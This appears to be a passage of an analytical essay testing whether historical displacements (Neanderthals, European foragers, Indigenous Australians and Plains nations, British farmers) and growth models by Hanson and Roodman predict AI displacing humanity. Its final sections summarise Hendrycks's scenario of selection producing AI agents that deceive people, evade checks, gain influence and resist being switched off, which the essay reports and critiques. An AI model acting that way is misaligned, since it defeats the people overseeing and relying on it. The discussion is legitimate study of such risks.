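*More than 2 million Indigenous people lived in Australia in 1788*, a Hindustan Times article by researchers describing their 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives a far higher central estimate of 2.22 million, with a likely range of roughly one to four million. An earlier version of the study, *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* (Williams, Tobler and colleagues, 2024), estimated 2.51 million and explains the three methods.

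The first method assumes that 1,000 to 2,000 people arrived 50,000 years ago, uses radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to estimate how fast their numbers grew, and gives a population of about 1.2 million by 1788. Growth from 1,500 to 1.2 million over 50,000 years averages 0.013% a year, and a rate one-tenth higher would nearly double the result. The second method infers past population size from genetic diversity, and its estimates run from about 23,000 to nearly six million. The third calculates that the environment could feed up to 5.2 million foragers, but the population may not have reached that limit.

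The ranges are so wide that 2.22 million is only a rough middle value, but the old figure is hard to defend, and a population above a million seems likely. The size of the decline depends heavily on the starting figure. The table compares four starting figures with the 1861 population of about 185,000 and the low point of about 80,000 that the population historian L.R. Smith estimated for 1930.

| Population in 1788 | Fall by 1861 | Fall by 1930 |
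|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 38% | 73% |
| 1 million | 82% | 92% |
| 2.22 million | 92% | 96% |
| 4 million | 95% | 98% |

Even on the old estimate, the Indigenous population had fallen by nearly three-quarters by 1930. It has since recovered, and the 2021 census counted 812,728 people. The Australian Bureau of Statistics attributes part of the increase to better counting, a broader definition and people's greater willingness to identify as Indigenous.

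Disease probably killed the most people. Smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789, within 15 months of the fleet's arrival and before the colonists had taken much land. James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000* describes simulations in which the virus spread along the coast and the major rivers of the south-east. If it killed 60% of those it infected, between 40,000 and 220,000 people died. The simulations make it very unlikely that the outbreak began with Indonesian fishermen on the north coast, as some historians had thought. One of the researchers says in Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak* that the most likely source is dried smallpox scabs the fleet's doctors carried for inoculation. It is still unknown whether anyone released the virus deliberately. Two more waves of smallpox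 followed in the nineteenth century, along with measles, influenza and tuberculosis.

The 2026 study estimates 2.06 million excess deaths among Indigenous Australians between 1788 and 1861. The researchers calculated this from the fall in population, so its accuracy depends on the starting population figure, and their model can't reliably divide the deaths between disease and violence. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Australia's Indigenous Population Was 7 Times Larger Than Estimated, Study Finds* that they still name disease as the main cause.

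Colonists also killed many people. Historians at the University of Newcastle in Australia spent eight years mapping massacres from 1788 to 1930, counting only incidents in which attackers killed at least six relatively undefended people. They found 438 massacres with 10,374 Indigenous victims, according to SBS's *The massacre map's research into colonial-era violence has revealed its final grim toll*. This leaves out smaller killings and unrecorded ones. Williams and colleagues cite studies that put all frontier killings in the tens of thousands, and possibly above 100,000. Even 100,000 would be only about 5% of the estimated excess deaths. But violence also drove people off the land that fed them, and hungry people are more likely to die of an infection.

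The law did little to restrain any of this. Britain treated Australia as land that legally belonged to nobody, so it made no treaties and paid for almost nothing. Police, soldiers and other officials took part in about half of the killings covered by one stage of the massacre research, according to the University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022). In 1838 a court did convict some of the men who carried out a massacre at Myall Creek. Williams and colleagues note that later accounts of such attacks increasingly left out the number of dead, which suggests the convictions led other killers to keep quiet. Lyndall Ryan, the historian who led the mapping project, told The Area News that more massacres took place after 1860 than before.

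In 1992, the High Court of Australia rejected the idea that the land had belonged to nobody, in a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders. Indigenous groups have since won legal rights over large areas, mostly in remote regions. They have recovered much less of the fertile south-east, where colonists had long ago turned the land into private farms and cities.

### Tasmania

In Tasmania, violence accounted for much more of the loss. The University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country* conservatively estimates that 4,000 Aboriginal people lived there before the British came in 1803. By 1830 there were only a few hundred. The encyclopedia article *Black War* cites a historian who thinks that both Aboriginal people and colonists were in good health in 1819, and that infectious disease took hold only in the late 1820s. If so, disease can't explain the early decline. She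 blames most of that decline on settlers' violence.

The fighting was worst during the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s. Aboriginal fighters raided outlying farms with some success. A historian quoted by the Australian website So That We Remember estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the east of the island when the war began, and that colonists killed about 600 of them over eight years. That is 75 deaths a year in a population averaging about 550, or nearly 14% killed each year. Only 260 of these killings are on record, but even those would give a rate of about 6%. Ryan explains in *The long shadow of remembrance* that historians still dispute how many of the victims died in massacres.

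The colonial government then rounded up the survivors and sent most of them to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast. About 220 lived there in 1833, but fewer than fifty remained by 1847, mainly because of respiratory disease. The Aboriginal Tasmanians have living descendants, between 6,000 and 23,000 of them in 2016 depending on the definition, although for much of the twentieth century many people believed the group had died out.

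### The North American plains

Smallpox also reached the northern plains well before industry did. *In Want Of Nourishment For To Keep Them Alive* (Hodge 2012) describes an epidemic that killed people across the region in 1780–82. It did the most damage in the maize-growing villages along the upper Missouri River. Farming gave the villagers no protection, and living close together may have made the epidemic worse. It also killed large numbers of bison hunters, who moved around in smaller groups.

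Another epidemic came up the Missouri in 1837 on a fur company's steamboat. It reduced the Mandan, one of the village peoples, from at least 1,600 to fewer than 200. No comparably good figure exists for the plains as a whole. In the United States, the 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans, close to the population's lowest point. The 2020 census counted 3.7 million, or 9.7 million including people who also reported another race.

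For the nations that lived by hunting bison, the destruction of the herds was the worst blow after disease. According to NBER's *The Loss of the Bison and the Well-Being of Indigenous Nations* (2022), unrestricted hunting in the late nineteenth century reduced the bison population from nearly eight million to fewer than 500 in less than twenty years. The slaughter was industrial in that railways carried the hides to distant tanneries, which made them into leather, some of it for the belts that drove factory machines.

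In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, the economists Donn Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones measured some of the harm that losing the bison did to children's growth. They used the heights of over 15,000 Native Americans, which the anthropologist Franz Boas collected between 1889 and 1903, to compare people of different ages in nations that lost the bison quickly and in nations that lost them slowly. They found that height fell by 5 to 9 cm more in the nations that lost the bison quickly. People in those nations had been unusually tall, and the fall more than wiped out their advantage. The comparison probably understates the damage, because it leaves out any harm that both groups suffered and can't include children who died.

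Hunger made the government's terms much harder to refuse. The Lakota had fought the United States well enough to win a treaty in 1868 that promised them a large reservation, including the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. An 1887 law divided many reservations into family plots and opened the rest to settlers. Native American landholdings nationwide fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Soldiers also killed people, including well over a hundred Lakota at Wounded Knee in 1890, but by then the plains nations had lost most of their land.

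Today the U.S. federal government holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation for the Black Hills. The Lakota and other Sioux nations want the land back and have refused the money, which has grown with interest to more than a billion dollars.

### What industry added

Spain had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires by the middle of the sixteenth century. All three were farming states without factories, so these conquests can't be used in the argument about AI as victories for industry. Neither can the smallpox epidemic of 1780–82. The First Fleet is a borderline case because Britain had some cotton mills in 1788, but the fleet's ships were wooden sailing vessels, and similar ships could have carried the infection that killed so many people around Sydney a century earlier.

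Industry contributed more over time. British mills bought wool from sheep that grazed on land taken from Aboriginal people. Steamboats and railways carried settlers, soldiers and infections into places that had been hard to reach, and the market for leather made it profitable to kill millions of bison. Most of the people who moved onto the land were still farmers and herders. In Australia especially, the process resembled the arrival of farmers in prehistoric Europe, except that an industrial economy supported the settlers.

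This complicates premise 2, the claim that successors win because their way of life is more productive. Productivity helps explain why Britain could keep sending people and weapons. But Indigenous Australians were vulnerable to smallpox because they had no previous exposure to it, and that would have been equally true if a visitor from a poor farming country had brought it.

### Why some outsiders kept their land or autonomy

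Many of those who held out lived on land the newcomers didn't want or couldn't easily reach. Williams and colleagues compared the number of people each part of Australia could have supported with the number observers later recorded there. The gap widened with time since colonisation and was smallest in the tropical north, far from the main settlements, although it also narrowed in the far south. Quillette (2025) notes that foragers and farmers coexisted in Australia for nearly two hundred years. A family of nine Pintupi lived by foraging in the western deserts until 1984.

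Poor land protects people only while it stays poor. The Lakota lost the Black Hills after the army found gold there, despite their treaty with the United States. They could not enforce the treaty while the government that had signed it wanted the land. A century later, a court recognised their claim under the treaty, whereas Aboriginal Tasmanians had no such claim.

Armed resistance worked better where a people had enough military strength. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europeans, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and stayed independent for another forty years. Like Japan, it had a state that could collect taxes and raise a large army. The Aboriginal people of eastern Tasmania fought skilfully, but with a population of a thousand they could not replace their losses, while the colony could bring in more settlers.

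Some groups have survived because the newcomers changed their minds about what they were entitled to do. Since 1987 Brazil's policy has been to avoid contact with isolated peoples unless their survival is at risk. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants still live by foraging and attack visitors. These policies came after farmers and states had taken most of the world's good land, when leaving the rest alone meant giving up fairly little.

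### Foragers and smallholders today

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who still live mainly by foraging. Many hunters also trade, work for wages or receive government payments, so the total depends on who counts as a forager. Foragers are probably fewer than one person in a thousand today, whereas everyone lived by foraging twelve thousand years ago.

Smallholders have done far better. Roughly 500 million farms of less than two hectares support something like two billion people, about a quarter of humanity. Many of these families also earn wages in towns, and few live entirely on what they grow. They own a small share of the world's wealth, so they fit Hanson's description of marginalised holdouts, but they have survived two centuries of industry.

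### Did farmers exterminate foragers?

Hanson has argued on his blog that people should let digital minds develop their own cultures, and says he finds it inexplicable that anyone expects those minds to exterminate humans soon afterwards. A reader objected that a highly competitive culture would not leave weaker people in possession of useful resources. One participant replied that industry now dominates the world without exterminating traditional farmers, and that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. Another answered that this was true only in a very technical sense, because until very recently farmers exterminated foragers wherever they reached them, and the survivors lived in places farmers could not easily reach or did not value.

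The first participant has the facts right. The part of the claim about industry and farmers is true in more than a technical sense, since two billion people are hard to call a remnant. But the survival of some foragers offers little reassurance, because some can survive even when more than 90% of the population is lost, as probably happened in Australia.

The second participant is largely right about the land. Most recent foragers have lived in deserts, the Arctic and remote forests, and the wetlands of the lower Rhine sheltered foragers in prehistoric Europe for the same reason. But "exterminated" is too strong. Foragers in the Baltic took up farming, and in Germany and Spain many eventually joined farming communities. Even in Sydney, where smallpox and colonists arrived first, the original inhabitants did not disappear. Shane Ingrey of the Gujaga Foundation, an Aboriginal organisation,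 says in James Cook University's account that people were fishing in the harbour again within a month or so of the epidemic. Their descendants stayed around the harbour until the 1880s, when the authorities forced those who remained onto a reserve at La Perouse, where some still live.

Farmers rarely killed every forager they met, but they usually took the land they wanted. Foragers who lost their land could seldom go on living as foragers, though they might survive as farmers, labourers or wards of the state, and their numbers might recover within a few generations.

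## What the cases share and how far they can be extrapolated

The five cases cover Hanson's three transitions. Farming and industry each appear twice, once where they arose and once among people they reached from outside.

| Incumbent | Successor | Fate of outsiders | Fate of builders | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Modern humans | Extinction, apart from a small ancestry share | Became the successor | Uncertain, probably competition combined with small numbers |
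| Foragers of the Fertile Crescent | Farmers | Many foragers in Anatolia took up farming | Conversion | Farming fed more people, who then could not go back |
| Foragers of Europe | Farmers of Anatolian descent | From near-extinction in Britain to conversion in the Baltic | Their descendants spread across Europe | Farmers' higher population density |
| Farmers of Britain | Industrial society | Japan converted | Conversion over generations, with ruin for many weavers | Industry's faster growth, and farms that could feed it |
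| Indigenous peoples of Australia and the North American plains | Settlers from industrialising states | Heavy loss of life and land, then survival as minorities | Gained land and markets | Disease, then loss of land |

The fates of outsiders ranged from conversion to extinction, but in no row did the builders as a population lose out to what they had built. The last column only partly supports premise 2, that successors win because their way of life is more productive. Productivity explains the three middle rows well, but it may have had little to do with the end of the Neanderthals, and smallpox would have killed people around Sydney however productive the British economy was.

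### Wider sharing with each transition

Hanson thinks each transition shared its gains more widely than the last, and he guesses that only a tenth of near-humans took part in the first. The cases loosely fit this pattern. Neanderthals contributed a small share of later human ancestry, Europe's foragers contributed a larger share in most regions, and a great many farming peoples have descendants in industrial economies. Australia is an exception, because its Indigenous population probably fell by more than 90% during the industrial transition, which should have been the most inclusive.

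Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the first is a guess about a period with very little data. If the trend did continue, the next transition would include nearly everyone. Hanson admits that he forecasts the opposite. Copies of about a thousand people, or one in eight million of those now alive, would fill his em economy. His forecast relies on the history of growth, while the history of sharing supports a much more hopeful one.

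### The growth-mode model

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised for the web in May 2000) divides the past two million years into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

Nobody recorded world output before the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population figures, because income per person stayed fairly constant for most of history. Hanson used De Long's series back to 10,000 BCE. For earlier dates he substituted newer population estimates, based partly on genetics, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

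He first tried adding exponentials together, one for each mode. A new mode starts very small but grows faster than the old one, so it eventually accounts for most of the total. This needed four terms to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious way of life. It seemed to be there because industry had taken over more gradually than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore combined the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

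*C*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the contribution of the old mode, *y* that of the new one, and *a* determines how they combine. When *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When *a* is very large, the result is simply whichever of *x* and *y* is bigger, so growth switches abruptly to the new rate when *y* overtakes *x*. Differentiating the logarithm of *C* gives the growth rate for any positive *a*:

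growth of *C* = (1 − *w*) × growth of *x* + *w* × growth of *y*, where *w* = *y*ᵃ/(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)

The overall rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and *a* controls how fast the weight *w* moves from the old mode to the new. Hanson's best fit had three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output | *a* for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
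| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. The model behind these estimates had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials with the same number of free parameters. A single curve of smoothly accelerating growth fit much worse, with an error of 10%, and reached infinite output in 2004.

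In the model, a new mode can exist on a small scale long before it affects the total, so Hanson looked for things that were already growing at the industrial rate before industry dominated. One candidate is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He treats this as weak evidence that the industrial mode depends on networks of specialists who share knowledge.

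The 6.3-year doubling time is a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in the model it was still speeding up because the transition was only half complete. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), Hanson's parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. This failure is significant because the forecast for the next growth mode starts from the 6.3-year figure. In Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, the growth rate observed over the last century is about 60 times the farming rate, and only the projected rate is 150 times the farming rate.

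### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes, in the sense Hanson needs, if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Hanson estimates that *a* is above 1 for farming and foraging, which makes them substitutes, and below 1 for industry and farming, which makes them complements.

In the formula, one more unit of the old mode's output adds (*x*/*C*)^(*a*−1) to the total. Suppose the new mode grows from the same size as the old one to ten times that size. With the farming estimate of *a*, 2.4, the value of an extra unit of foraging falls by 94%. With the industry estimate, 0.094, the value of an extra unit of farming triples.

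The old mode's share of total income, 1 − *w*, still falls in both cases, but much more slowly for complements. As the new mode grows from a tenth of the old one's size to ten times its size, the old share drops from 99.6% to 0.4% with the farming estimate, but only from 55% to 45% with the industry estimate. Incumbents whose work complements the new mode can thus grow richer while becoming less important, much as Britain's landowners did, whereas those who face a substitute become both poorer and less important.

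This fits the difference between Europe's foragers, who needed the land that farmers cleared, and Britain's farmers, who fed industry's workers. But we can't tell from the model who benefits from a complementary resource. Wool was a complement to British mills, so the mills made Australian pasture more valuable. This did not benefit the people already living there, who did not use the land to produce wool.

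The two values of *a* also have less evidence behind them than the history suggests. Hanson inferred *a* from how sharply the growth of world output changed, without measuring competition between foragers and farmers, and a sharp change could have other causes. Industry might look gradual because it took two centuries to spread between countries, even if it displaced older work quickly wherever it arrived. The farming estimate also depends on the dates and sizes of prehistoric populations, which are very uncertain.

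### Hanson's forecast for the next mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will exceed industry's growth rate by about the same factor as earlier modes exceeded their predecessors'. He also includes the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past accelerations gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one of the three ratios compares brain size with economic output.

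The timing of the next mode is less clear. If a mode ends after as many doublings of output as foraging or farming brought, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth while a mode dominates gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson tested the method by fitting his models to data only up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth and put the industrial transition around 2060, forty years later than when fitted to the full data. He concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

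Hanson's forecasts also changed from version to version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within fifty years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), published the same month, he used a model of investment to estimate that the change was about a century and a half away. The May 2000 version of the growth-mode paper gives a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years". His abstract of December 2000 shortens this to days, but says the evidence now only "weakly suggests" the change.

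The later text also has a more cautious conclusion. In the May version, the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while in the wording Holden Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, it "could see" one. Both versions make the forecast conditional on taking the sequence of modes seriously and on the next transition resembling earlier ones. Hanson allows that growth may be approaching fundamental limits and calls the model's implications "fantastic", though he notes that a forecast of farming or industry would once have sounded just as strange.

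Such a mode could marginalise people without taking anything from them. Suppose world output starts at 100, and a new sector produces 0.1% of it and doubles every month while the rest of the economy stays the same size.

| Month | New sector | Old economy | Old economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 99.9 | 97% |
| 10 | 102 | 99.9 | 49% |
| 15 | 3,277 | 99.9 | 3% |
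| 20 | 104,858 | 99.9 | 0.1% |

The new sector matches the old economy after about ten months. Halfway to that point, it is still only 3% of the total, which leaves little time to react. The old economy has not shrunk, and its members could be living exactly as before. But this calculation simply adds the two sectors together and assumes that neither affects the other. If the new sector also competes for the old economy's land and energy, the old economy's figure in the middle column will not stay at 99.9.

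### Separate jumps or continuous acceleration

The history of growth can also be described as one long acceleration. Roodman, who wrote his paper while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, models it with an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Growth is steady if *B* is 0, but speeds up as the economy gets larger if *B* is positive. This could happen because more people and more wealth produce more inventions, and everyone can use an invention at the same time. Roodman adds random shocks and fits the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His preferred value for *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. If one doubling took 20 years, that doubling and the infinite series of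 doublings after it would take about 63 years in total. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either expand greatly, most likely because of AI, or collapse. He does not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. Like Hanson's model, his equation fits recent growth poorly. Without the shocks, the time remaining until output becomes infinite is 1/(*B* × growth rate). For that to happen in 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

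Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the older data can't support such a curve. The best-known version, by the economist Michael Kremer, uses population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE that Garfinkel traces to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, calls the method behind all six of the population datasets it considers "educated guess-work". Hanson's model is open to the same objection, because De Long used the same population source as Kremer for those millennia.

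An example from the comments under Garfinkel's post shows how much this matters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, supposed that output grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a plausible increase of roughly a hundredfold before the year 1, and the evidence for an acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions disappears.

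Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, few people could read, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, since they would all have to change together. Garfinkel answered that the changes did happen within the same few centuries, even if historians can't fully explain why. Christiano also objected that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if growth accelerated continuously.

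In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in bursts. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. But he pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, although any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. He also doubted that separate jumps make the future any calmer. Roodman notes in his paper that if each of Hanson's modes brings on a faster one, the sequence also leads to an explosion.

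Garfinkel seems right about the data, and neither model deserves much confidence as a forecast. A good fit to the estimates is weak evidence when the estimates are partly guesses, because guesses are often smoother than real events. This may be why most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's predicted ranges, when only a fifth would if the model were well calibrated. Still, the growth rate has changed enormously at least once, so the steady growth of the past century is not a safe guide to the next one. Christiano draws a similarly limited conclusion from the record, that another acceleration may or may not come.

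The dispute over whether world output grew in jumps or smoothly matters less for displacement, since ancient DNA shows in either case that farmers replaced most of the foragers' ancestry in Germany. The growth data do not provide a reliable pattern for the size and timing of the next transition. Hanson extrapolates from two past accelerations in economic output, and one of them ends in a growth rate that the world has not reached. Karnofsky finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern.

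### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Suppose one sets growth aside and just counts. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After three successes in three trials, it weights each value of *p* by *p*³, the probability of that record given that value. The weighted average of *p* is the integral of *p*⁴ divided by the integral of *p*³, or (1/5)/(1/4), which is 4/5.

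A new way of life displaced the old one in all three past transitions, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/5 chance that the next transition will displace the dominant way of life too. If humanity is the incumbent, that is its chance of being displaced. But humanity is also building AI, and none of the three populations that built a new way of life lost its place to it. Applied to the builders in the same three transitions, the rule gives humanity a (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 1/5, chance of being displaced.

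Neither number is reliable. With so few trials, both depend heavily on the starting assumption. Another standard assumption, which gives extra weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1, changes the answers to 7/8 and 1/8. The trials also aren't independent, since industry arose in societies that farming had made possible, and there is no reason to think that *p* was the same for a meeting of two human species as for the spread of steam power.

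The count of three out of three is also skewed because people call something a transition only if a new way of life came to dominate. Displacement is therefore part of the definition, and new ways of living that failed to spread are left out. The count of builders is unrepresentative too. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that the first societies to make such a change are by definition unusual. While a few villagers were cultivating cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering. Most people who have ever encountered a new way of life did so as outsiders, so counting people instead of populations would make the record look much worse.

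Which count applies to AI depends on two questions that more arithmetic won't settle: whether AI systems would compete with people for what they need, and whether humans would stand in the same relation to AI as earlier builders did to their successors.

### Insular religious groups as successors

In blog posts since 2024, Hanson has suggested that today's dominant culture may lose its place before AI can take it. He argues that falling birth rates will shrink the industrial world's population and slow innovation, while insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), keep growing. He compares these groups to the early Christians, who went from a small sect to the majority in the Roman Empire.

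The arithmetic is the same as for a new growth mode, only slower. A group of half a million people that doubled every 20 years would pass eight billion after 14 doublings, or 280 years. Such a group could overtake a richer society that is better at making almost everything, but it would have to keep nearly all its children from leaving for that society, which would welcome them. Few groups have kept up such growth for that long.

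The forecast fits poorly with the rule that people who keep to old methods lose their place, since the Amish have refused much of industrial life and yet would prevail. The forecast also depends heavily on when AI arrives. Hanson's 2016 estimate of two to four centuries for conventional AI would give a group that doubles every twenty years time to double ten to twenty times. If AI arrives within forty years, the group will only have quadrupled.

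## Whether AI would compete with people as earlier successors did

Farmers displaced most of Europe's foragers because both groups needed the same land and farmers could support more people on it. That history is a guide to AI only if something similar would make AI systems compete with people. Writers have suggested several possible causes, including superior intelligence and cheaper labour, and some resemble the causes of past transitions much more than others.

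### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton makes much the same forecast as Hanson without using the history of growth. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he called succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable, and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
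3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

The forecast of displacement depends on the fourth step, the only one about who ends up in charge. The first three are about whether anyone will build such systems. The second step claims more than Sutton needs, because developers already train systems whose workings they can't fully explain.

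Sutton includes augmented humans among the possible successors, which allows for conversion: people might improve their own minds with AI, much as foragers' children learned to sow wheat. The new dominant population would then descend from the old one, and the holdouts would be people who could not or would not augment themselves. The four steps make this neither more nor less likely than succession by machines alone.

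The best evidence for the fourth step is the position of humans among animals. Many animals are stronger or faster than people, yet according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the world's mammals by weight. The paper credits intelligence, especially the collective intelligence of organised groups. But people were about as intelligent before farming as after it, and they were rare for most of the time before it. Intelligence made human dominance possible, but people also needed many generations of accumulated knowledge.

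The fourth step fits poorly with the history of human populations. Nobody has established that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. Europe's farmers prevailed over its foragers largely through numbers, and smallpox killed people around Sydney regardless of their intelligence. Ethiopia and Japan kept their independence through organisation, and the Aboriginal fighters of eastern Tasmania lost because there were too few of them.

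This is not very reassuring, because AI could have the advantages that did decide those cases. Even on the frontier, farmers needed about 23 years to double their numbers, whereas anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained AI system as quickly as a file. Copies could also share what they learn. AI systems might therefore outcompete people through numbers and organisation, even if no single system were cleverer than a person.

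Sutton himself sees a difficulty with how AI systems would organise. An AI might send out a copy to study a new subject, then absorb what the copy had learned. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals that changed or destroyed the original. AI systems that had to guard against their own copies would find it harder to act together, but they could still displace people, as rival European empires did.

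The fourth step also depends on what intelligence means. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". That definition makes it nearly a truism that a more intelligent system will tend to gain resources if its goals require them. But it's uncertain whether AI systems will have such goals. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without trying to acquire anything.

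### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI systems that seek power, even if nobody sets out to build them. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
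- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable rivals, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, because companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

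He then imagines companies giving AI agents goals and rules. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it sometimes makes more money, and other companies adopt it. After it goes months without an obvious mistake, they stop checking its work. They also keep agents that would be disruptive to switch off. In the end, the most common agents are good at deceiving people, gaining influence and staying in operation.

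Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. If every copy has the same trait as its original, the equation reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* measures the trait, *w* is the number of copies made of an agent, and a bar marks an average. Suppose that 10% of agents cut corners (*z* = 1) and the rest don't (*z* = 0), and that companies make an average of 1.2 copies of each corner-cutter and one copy of each other agent. The average of *w* is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the corner-cutters' share rises by about 1.8 percentage points in the first round. The ratio of corner-cutters to other agents grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so corner-cutters make up half of all agents after about 12 rounds and 90% after about 24. Human generations take decades, but Hendrycks thinks that many AI generations could eventually pass within minutes.

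Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that puts people out of work counts, and so does one that helps other AIs but not humans. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to establish but less alarming. The power loom spread at the expense of handloom weavers, so it was selfish in nearly the same sense, though it could not deceive anyone. He answers that AI agents, unlike looms, can act for themselves and may eventually no longer need people.

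He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play better than Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers had not predicted. Developers did give up transparency for better performance, but AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue. This history therefore shows that competition can make AI harder to understand, not that it makes AI seek power.

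### Who controls the copying

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from having puppies. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody chooses which ones reproduce, but the result of breeding depends on what the breeder wants.

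Biologists usually consider animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they escape that control. Boudry and Friederich judged that AI systems were still domesticated at the time of writing. OpenAI's staff, for example, decided what to build and release after GPT-4. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself that competed in the wild.

They list other ways AI differs from evolving animals. Animals inherit nearly all their traits from their parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Sutton similarly describes AI as the start of an age of design, in which AIs design other AIs instead of replicating. If he is right, biological evolution is a rather poor model for how future AIs will develop.

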